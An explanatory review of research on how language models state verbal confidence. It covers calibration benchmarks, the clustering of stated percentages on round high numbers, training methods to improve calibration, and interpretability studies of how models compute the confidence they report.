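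Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that always writes 85% is overconfident by 35 points on a test where it gets half the answers right and underconfident by 10 points where it gets 95% right. The prompt may have added to the underconfidence here. The researchers asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the figures when they did not add up to 1.

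A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives both for a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Its error measure squares the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The table shows some of the leaderboard's models as Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed them on 1 May 2026. The last column shows the approximate error each model would have at the same accuracy if it always stated 100% confidence.

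| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always wrote 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

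When the benchmark came out in early 2025, every model had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80. Gemini's error is now 51, but that is only 3 points better than it would get by writing 100% every time. Almost all of the improvement comes from getting more answers right. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are each about 17 points below the figure in the last column, so their stated confidence was somewhat lower than 100%.

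Another entry on Scale's leaderboard has almost the same accuracy as Gemini, 46.5%, and an error of only 20, so a model can answer very hard questions without being this overconfident. An error of about 20 can also come from high accuracy alone. On HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right. At that accuracy, a model that wrote 100% on every question would have an error of about 20 even if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

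The way the benchmark was built also raises the errors. Question writers could submit a question for review only if several leading models failed on it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. This filter favors questions with a tempting wrong answer, on which models are likely to be both confident and mistaken. According to Wikipedia, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that the official answers to around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. A model that confidently gives the true answer when the official one is wrong counts as overconfident.

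Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better on a test with a different design. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Gemini had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and an ECE of 0.086, about half the 0.173 it would have had by always writing 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.0% right with an ECE of 0.069. Unlike Gemini, it erred toward underconfidence, and did so on all four types of question. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an accuracy of 55.3% and an ECE of 0.344.

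Part of the good result may come from the scale in the prompt, on which 100 means certain and 25 means a random guess among four options. A model that can detect when it is guessing can therefore take the appropriate number from the prompt. Flash-Lite was given the same scale and stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than they would have earned by guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The two best models scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

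High accuracy has not removed overconfidence from newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a September test of AI agents answering questions. On the easier version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5, but 82.9% were right. Writing 100 for all of them would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by only 1.5 points. On the version with buried evidence, it gave 118 answers in this confidence range, with an average confidence of 98.4 and an accuracy of 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale and was close to calibrated on the easier version.

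The gap was much larger for a model that rated its chance of solving open problems in mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on 87 conjectures in geometric analysis. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7% and none was below 50%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50% every time. Often the model had found a plausible way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler problem and was as confident as if it had a full proof.

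The probabilities still helped pick out the more promising conjectures. The model solved two of the 42 conjectures it had given a probability of 50% to 59%, and three of the eight it had given 80% to 89%. The AUROC over all 87 was 0.714. This figure is uncertain because there were so few successes, but someone deciding which conjectures to give the model could have used the ranking and ignored the percentages.

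Holding accuracy steady helps show whether calibration differs between models for other reasons. LifeEval, one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, comes close to doing this. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compute the true probability from US government life tables. The best possible predictions would fall within the range only 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%.

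Their calibration varied much more. Claude Haiku 3 stated 79.8% on average and had an ECE of 0.267, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53.4% and had an ECE of 0.025. The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. Accuracy can't explain this gap, so it is a real difference in calibration. But working out the chance of reaching 85 from knowledge about mortality is a different skill from recognizing that one may have misremembered the winner of a prize. The reasoning models were also generally newer, and their training differed in more than one way.

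### Percentages against hedges

Few people ask a chatbot for a percentage. They are more likely to judge its confidence by whether it uses phrases such as "I believe" or "probably". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared percentages with such phrases on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They trained a small network on people's 0-to-100 ratings of hedged sentences, then used it to convert the wording of each answer into a number. They tested the models with the plain question and with a prompt that told them to hedge when uncertain.

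| Model | ECE, percentage | ECE, wording of plain answer | ECE, wording when told to hedge | AUROC, percentage | AUROC, wording when told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All four models had large calibration errors when they stated a percentage. SimpleQA is hard, and GPT-5 mini answers only about 20% of its questions correctly, but the expected calibration error (ECE) excludes questions that a model declined to answer.

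Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were useless for finding its mistakes, with an AUROC at chance, but when the prompt told it to hedge, its wording separated right answers from wrong ones well. GPT-5's percentages were informative, while its hedges were barely better than chance. A model that states poor percentages may therefore still have usable information about its own reliability.

Some of Claude's improvement may come from declining to answer, since the AUROC counts a refusal as zero confidence. Converting words into numbers is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

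They also gave GPT-5 more room to reason, which improved both its percentages and its hedges. Written reasoning had no such benefit in the 2023 tests by Tian and colleagues. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a better Brier score with standard reasoning effort (0.117) than with low effort (0.141), but raising the effort further did not help. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so some of this gain may not come from better self-knowledge.

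### Six models and three handwritten answers

If a model's typical percentage is mostly a habit, a user who sees "88%" learns more about the model than about the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found this pattern in October 2026 with a very narrow task. Three community college students had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match the answers to their writers, a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match.

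The texts are not what a reader would expect from the students' ages. The youngest student wrote formally and said he was unsure whether he was happy, while the oldest wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. The table shows accuracy and average stated confidence for the prompt with no background information. The correlation between confidence and being right includes that prompt and three others that added a description of the source or advice about the task.

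| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The most accurate model gave one of the lowest confidence percentages, and the least accurate gave the highest. Within each model, confidence was either almost unrelated to whether a match was right or slightly higher when the match was wrong. Lee concludes that stated confidence is a far better predictor of which model wrote it than of whether the answer is correct.

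Lee draws this conclusion from the averages and the weak correlations without testing the two against each other, but it can be roughly checked against the published figures. The study scored 3,225 responses and used 2,019 of them for the confidence result. Differences between models account for about 60% of the variance in stated confidence, calculated from each model's average and standard deviation. Within a single model, being right or wrong accounts for at most 7.5% (the square of 0.27). That maximum is for GPT-4o, which tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong.

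All 2,019 responses concern the same three texts, so the result is much narrower than their number might suggest. A model can normally use its confidence to distinguish questions it knows from questions it doesn't. Here it would have had to distinguish its successful attempts at one puzzle from its failed ones, which is far harder. The most natural inference, that formal writing comes from an older person, is also wrong in this puzzle. A model that follows this cue will be more confident when it is wrong, so negative correlations are unsurprising. The three matches in a session also depend on one another, which makes the correlations less certain than the number of responses implies.

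On broader sets of questions, stated confidence does help predict whether an answer is correct. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, and GPT-5's percentages on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.72. The large difference between models in how much confidence they state probably does extend beyond the puzzle. Given identical texts, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Fable 5 stated confidence levels about 20 points apart.

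Even this level depends on the prompt. In another version, Lee asked for a percentage for each of the three possible writers and reported their spread as entropy, which is zero when one writer gets 100% and about 1.58 bits when all three get equal shares. GPT-4o averaged 1.34 bits, so the largest of its three percentages averaged at most about 62%, compared with the 86% it stated for a single match. For DeepSeek V4, the same calculation gives at most 73%, compared with 88%. As with the lists of guesses in 2023, the numbers were lower when the model had to divide 100% among the alternatives.

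The two OpenAI models in the study are about two years apart. Average confidence fell from 86% for GPT-4o to 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose from 25% to 63%, so confidence nearly matched accuracy in the newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. Lee considers these changes consistent with deliberate training for calibration. However, on the agents' questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was above 98 and it was right about 82% of the time, so any such training did not carry over to every task.

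## Why the same few high percentages recur

An average confidence of 88% can come from a wide spread of percentages or from a few repeated numbers. To examine the individual numbers, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models about 3,100 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant absolute certainty.

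| Model | Most frequent number | Share of answers with it | Accuracy of those answers | Share of the top three numbers | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 17 |

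The scale has 101 values, and no model used more than 28 of them. A preference for round numbers could explain why GPT-5.2 writes 95 instead of 94, but 55 is just as round as 95, so something else must explain why the numbers are high.

### How "95" gets chosen

After "Confidence:", a language model tends to give higher probability to numbers that often followed similar phrases in its training text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted percentages in part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The counts peaked at multiples of five and ten, with especially high spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Many of these percentages did not express a writer's confidence in an answer. The researchers mention "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval" as likely contributors to the spikes.

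The question also affects the probabilities, but often too little to change the number. Suppose "95" has a probability of 0.5 on an easy question and 0.4 on a hard one, while "70" rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A program that always picks the most likely token will write 95 both times. Dai and Wang used this setting for the results in the table, so some of the repetition comes from the way the program picks tokens. Most of the roundness does not, because 88% of GPT-5.2's numbers on MMLU were still multiples of five when they had the program pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the two open models whose token probabilities they examined, multiples of five accounted for more than 90% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens.

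Dai and Wang changed the scale's end points to test whether the models' answers adapted to it. On a scale from 0 to 73, 95% confidence corresponds to about 69, and only a fifth of the numbers are multiples of five. GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of five 77% of the time, down from 94% on the usual scale. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's answers were clearly outside it.

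When the models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, the share of token probability on multiples of five fell from over 90% to just under 70%. Multiples of five are about equally common on both scales, so the fall suggests that the models partly converted high confidence to the new scale, where 95% corresponds to 19.

### How much a number can convey

Suppose a model only ever writes 79%, 87%, 93% or 98%, each on a quarter of its answers. A user who knew this could replace the four numbers with the letters A to D and lose nothing. It takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four equally likely values, so each number conveys two bits of information. The general formula is

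H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers that get a particular number and the sum runs over all the numbers used. Four values can never convey more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and they convey less if the model uses them unequally. If it writes 98% on 70% of its answers and each of the other numbers on 10%, the result is about 1.36 bits. Using all 101 values equally often would give 6.66 bits.

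This model never writes 86% or 88%, so the second digit of "87%" adds no information by ruling them out. Changing 87% to 87.35% every time wouldn't add any either. The number can provide at most two bits of information about whether an answer is correct, and it provides none if the answers in all four groups are right equally often.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The models used about 20 different confidence levels on average. Shen used 200 questions per test to fit a step function from stated confidence to accuracy, which could stay level or rise but never fall. This merged the 20 levels into about five on average, and in the worst cases into one. More questions might have justified more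 steps, but most of the differences between confidence levels did not correspond to detectable differences in accuracy.

A coarser scale therefore needn't lose much. In every model Dai and Wang tested, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the usual scale. It also appeared to improve calibration, reducing GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054. But that improvement depends on how the answers are grouped. When the groups contained equal numbers of answers instead of covering equal ranges of confidence, the ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

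### The same height at any accuracy

Accuracy in Shen's study ranged from 22% to 92% across models and tests, yet the median stated confidence was always between 80% and 100%. On the science questions, Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687, while Qwen2.5 14B got 91.8% right and had an ECE of 0.023. Shen concludes that larger models are better calibrated because their accuracy rises towards a nearly constant confidence level.

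A temperature adjustment can't correct numbers this far from the truth, because it pulls a confidence of 95% towards 50% but never below it. With the best temperature, Gemma 3 1B's ECE on the science questions was still 0.262. A correction that could also shift every confidence downwards reduced it to 0.030. Neither correction changes the order of the answers by confidence, so the AUROC stayed at 0.516, close to chance.

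In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) found even stronger clustering with a plain prompt that told the model to answer a trivia question and then state its confidence from 0 to 100. Seven chat models answered 524 TriviaQA questions and, on average, stated 95% or more on 91.7% of their answers. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated less than 50%.

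The few lower numbers carried some information. Questions that more of the models got wrong tended to receive lower average confidence, and the AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. The experiment used one prompt to ask for numbers and always took the most likely token, so other prompts or decoding settings might bring out more of this information.

### Imitation of human writing

Xiong and colleagues suggested that overconfident models may be imitating how people express confidence. An experiment on random numbers contradicts the simplest version of this explanation, in which a model writes whichever numbers are most common in its training text. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 15 pairs of open base and chat models for a random integer and computed the exact probability of each possible reply. Excluding the two ends of the range, the base models gave multiples of ten about as much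 probability as other numbers. The chat models almost completely avoided them.

Chat models avoid round numbers when asked for a random number and favor them when asked for a confidence, so they have no general preference for round numbers. *CBEval* (2024) found that the grades models gave essays also clustered on multiples of five. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) attributes models' "random" choices to the numbers people pick when asked for a random one, which may differ from the numbers people write most often. Models may still be imitating people, but the imitation would have to depend on the context.

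Ansari's results also show that post-training can greatly narrow a model's choice of number. All 15 chat models spread their probability less evenly than their base versions. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, with its reply already started as "Answer:", the chat version of Gemma 3 4B put practically all its probability on 17. Post-training might narrow the choice of confidence numbers in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test that or separate preference training from the other stages of post-training.

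Zhou and colleagues looked at what people mean by expressions of certainty. In the part of the Pile taken from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people giving it often used "I think" to correct someone politely.

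"100%" was a poor sign of certainty too. Of the 100 uses the researchers read, 44 involved a negation, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty.

If models learn these associations, a confident phrase in front of an answer might make the answer worse. To test this, the researchers added 50 phrases to trivia questions and let the model complete the answer. GPT-3's accuracy across four sets of questions averaged 47% after phrases expressing uncertainty and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. On TriviaQA, it was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". They also tried phrases with percentages, such as "I'm 90% sure it's". In 21 of 28 comparisons, the right answer had a lower probability after a phrase with 100% than after one with 90%. Accuracy also dropped sharply at 0%.

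This supports the idea that language models pick up how people use such phrases, including uses that have little to do with being right. But the researchers put the percentage in the prompt and measured the answer, whereas a model stating its confidence produces the percentage itself. Their counts also make high stated confidence harder to explain as simple copying. If "100%" usually expresses something other than certainty, its frequency in the text does little to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 100 on 68% of its answers. And 50% is one of the most common percentages in the Pile, but chat models rarely state it. A more plausible source is text that resembles a reply to a request for confidence, which could include the example conversations used in post-training. Imitating such text could produce both round and high numbers without any reward for them.

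All the distributions of stated confidence above come from prompts that asked for a number, so they don't show how often a chatbot gives a percentage without being asked. The closest observation is from a preliminary check by Cacioli, in which the base version of Llama 3 8B received only a question and the label for an answer, and didn't add a confidence. Chat models, which are trained to write for users, could behave differently.

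### Training on examples of low confidence

If repeating high numbers is a learned habit, training on lower ones should weaken it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this in April with the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model gave the highest possible confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554. The uncertainty in the first token's probabilities distinguished them better, with an AUROC of 0.701.

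Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and used the number of right answers to set the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. The plan failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%, and the model stated confidences at the top of the scale even more often than before.

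The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Of the 1,107 remaining questions, 963 had ten right answers out of ten, so 87% of the examples taught the model to write 95%. The model could easily reduce the loss by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter, which brought back 729 questions with no right answers, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the match between percentages and questions. The new model used almost only two numbers, 5% and 95%, about equally often. That one bit of information was more useful than the confidence the model had stated before. The numbers were still too extreme, since 77.1% of the answers at 95% were right, as were 22.3% of those at 5%.

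Accuracy was 49.7% this time, almost the same as after the failed attempt, so the false answers in the training data probably didn't cause the drop. The successful version wasn't in the registered plan, and it used one model and one training run.

Reinforcement learning has a related problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues studied the "confidence prior", the distribution of confidence values that a model states before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled ten answers to each question in a large set of mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. In all three models, fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

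As in the Amazon study of decision tokens, training has little to reinforce if the model rarely produces the better output, in this case a lower number. Under a reward that includes the Brier score, the push towards a number is

push = π × (u − J),

where π is the probability that the model writes this number, u is the average reward for writing it, and J is the average reward over all the numbers the model might write.

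Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 as its confidence 99% of the time and 0.40 the other 1%. Although 0.40 has a much lower average Brier penalty (0.24, compared with 0.54 for 0.95), the push towards it is only 0.003. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. At a 1% probability, 0.40 would also be missing from about 92% of the groups of eight answers that this study used for training.

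Wang and colleagues therefore added a supervised step, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave every answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model got a question right 30 times out of 50, its right answers had a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, they then took the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. For wrong answers, they trained the model only on the confidence, so that it wouldn't learn the faulty reasoning.

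They tested the result on eight benchmarks of mathematics and eight of general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning that rewards both correctness and a low Brier score.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Supervised step only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |
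| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

The supervised step also improved the average results of four other reinforcement learning methods that reward good confidence. Used alone, it worsened AUROC on the general benchmarks and raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306 on the easy problems of GSM8K. Accuracy there was almost 95%, so the model had become severely underconfident. Subsequent reinforcement learning reduced the ECE to 0.028.

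Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning without the supervised step only shifts a model between a few high numbers and doesn't teach it to recognize its mistakes. Their training curves support this, but their benchmark results only partly do, since reinforcement learning alone raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824. A narrow starting distribution seems to slow learning without preventing it. The supervised step also gave the model 34,900 examples based on measured correctness, so some of its benefit may come from that information rather than from the wider choice of numbers.

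On the mathematics benchmarks, the average number of different confidence values rose from 16 to 87, and the share of the three most common ones fell from 68% to 21%. But the finer values hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers repeated both stages of training with confidence in steps of 0.05, which allows only 21 values, the AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.863 for steps of 0.01.

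## How a model computes the confidence it states

A model that writes 95% on most answers may still write 80% when something in the network marks an answer as doubtful. The number would then be partly habit and partly self-assessment. Researchers can't tell from the output alone how much each contributes, so several groups have studied the computation behind the number in open models, whose internal values they can read and change.

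### Tools for reading and changing a network

For each token of its input, the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP block transforms the information already in the activation. An activation never depends on later text. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

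A linear probe tests whether an activation contains some piece of information. For example, it can predict whether an answer is correct using a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights fitted to examples. If the probe works on new questions, the activation contains the information, but the network may not use it.

Other tools change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Steering adds a chosen direction to it:

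new activation = h + αv,

where h is the original activation and α is the strength. To steer confidence, researchers usually take v to be the average activation in high-confidence cases minus the average in low-confidence cases. Patching replaces an activation with one saved from another run. Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by substituting an average over many questions. If the stated confidence changes, then the network was using that activation, or something computed from it, to produce the number.

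### Computed on request or stored in advance

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used these tools at Google DeepMind to find out when a model computes its confidence. They worked mainly with the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). It ended with "Confidence:".

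The model might compute its confidence from the question and the answer at that final colon. Or it might assess the answer while processing it, store the result and retrieve it when asked. In that case, the activation at the line break after the answer should already contain the confidence, even though the request comes later. Gemma's ratings did show some self-assessment, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

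The researchers first computed a steering direction from 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings and 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token before the answer, where the network predicts the answer's first word.

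In the patching experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with averages dropped the confidence ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation brought back none.

These results could also mean that the line break stores the answer itself, which later layers then assess. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved the line break's activation from one question to another. When a question with a high rating received the activation from a question with a low one, its rating fell. The opposite swap raised the rating. The effect was largest at layer 26. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any foreign activation causes. A stored answer would not explain why the rating rose, because an answer to one question rarely fits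 another.

Finally, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention between particular tokens in 12 layers at a time. The table shows how often this changed the first token of the rating.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as control | none |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
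| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon. But each block left most ratings unchanged, so the network probably has other routes as well. With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no more effect than the control. The researchers suggest that in this case the information travels through the instructions between the two, which are more than one hundred tokens long.

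Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses its answers automatically, before it has any sign that a rating will follow. The experiments better support the claim that the model stores its assessments than the claim that it makes them without such a sign, because the prompt's first sentence introduces a question and the model's earlier answer, and such text often precedes a judgment of the answer.

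### More than token probability

The stored confidence appears to contain more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activation at the line break explained a further 38%.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the additional information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But information that helps to predict the rating does not necessarily help to predict whether the answer is right. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

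The main pattern also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100, on mathematics problems, in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But on MMLU, the swaps had no statistically significant effect, and in Magistral, ablating the line break did not disrupt the ratings. Magistral's written reasoning contained information about confidence, which may have reached the ratings by other routes.

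### Components that push the number up

A stored self-assessment does not explain why stated confidence is so often too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce high numbers after wrong answers. They had two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions, including 14,267 from the PopQA set, and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

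For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the true answer replaced the model's own. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in the network had to come from the answer. They measured the preference for high numbers by a difference in logits:

D = average logit of the high numbers − average logit of the low numbers.

The high numbers were 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and the low ones were 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. D was calculated from the logit of each number's first token. Unlike a written percentage, D changes smoothly when the activations change, so it can be used to estimate how much each connection in the network contributes. Changes in D also correlated fairly well with changes in the stated number (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

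The true answer raised the model's confidence in some cases and lowered it in others. Zhao and colleagues searched for the components responsible in the cases where the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated between 74% and 79% of D on the two sets of open questions. In Qwen, most of the ten most important components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. Eight of the ten found on PopQA were also among the top ten on MMLU and on NQOpen, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

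A control experiment with Qwen showed that these components do not respond to whether an answer is true. In one case, the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", but the right answer was "politician". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement across the selected PopQA cases.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in D |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
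| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as the true answer did, and the search found the same ten components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components write a confidence for the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This resembles the "ownership bias" that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found by moving an answer between the assistant's turn and the user's. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the answer always stayed in the assistant's turn, so the model's confidence must also depend on whether the answer is the one it would have given.

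This conclusion is limited because the researchers kept only cases in which the true answer had lowered confidence. When they ran the search on cases in which it raised confidence, they found different components, and none of the original top ten were among the leading ones. The network as a whole may therefore be more sensitive to the truth than the first set of components suggests.

### Lower error without better discrimination

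Zhao and colleagues then changed the ten components while the models were stating their confidence. They ablated each component by replacing its activation with its average in the conversations that contained the true answer. They steered each component by subtracting from its activation part of the average difference between the original conversations and those with the true answer. The table gives results for all the PopQA questions.

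| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

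The ECE fell sharply, but a model that always states its average accuracy also has a low ECE. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would directly measure whether the model states higher confidence for correct answers than for wrong ones. The Brier scores provide an indirect check.

Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 in Llama reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but made the Brier score worse. The answers were the same and miscalibration almost certainly fell along with the ECE, so the stated confidences must have lost sharpness, meaning they carried less information about which answers were right.

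Llama's scores without any intervention suggest that it got roughly 20% of the questions right. Always stating 20% confidence would then give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, nearly the same as Llama's scores at its lowest ECE. Most of its improvement therefore seems to come from moving all its stated confidences towards its average accuracy.

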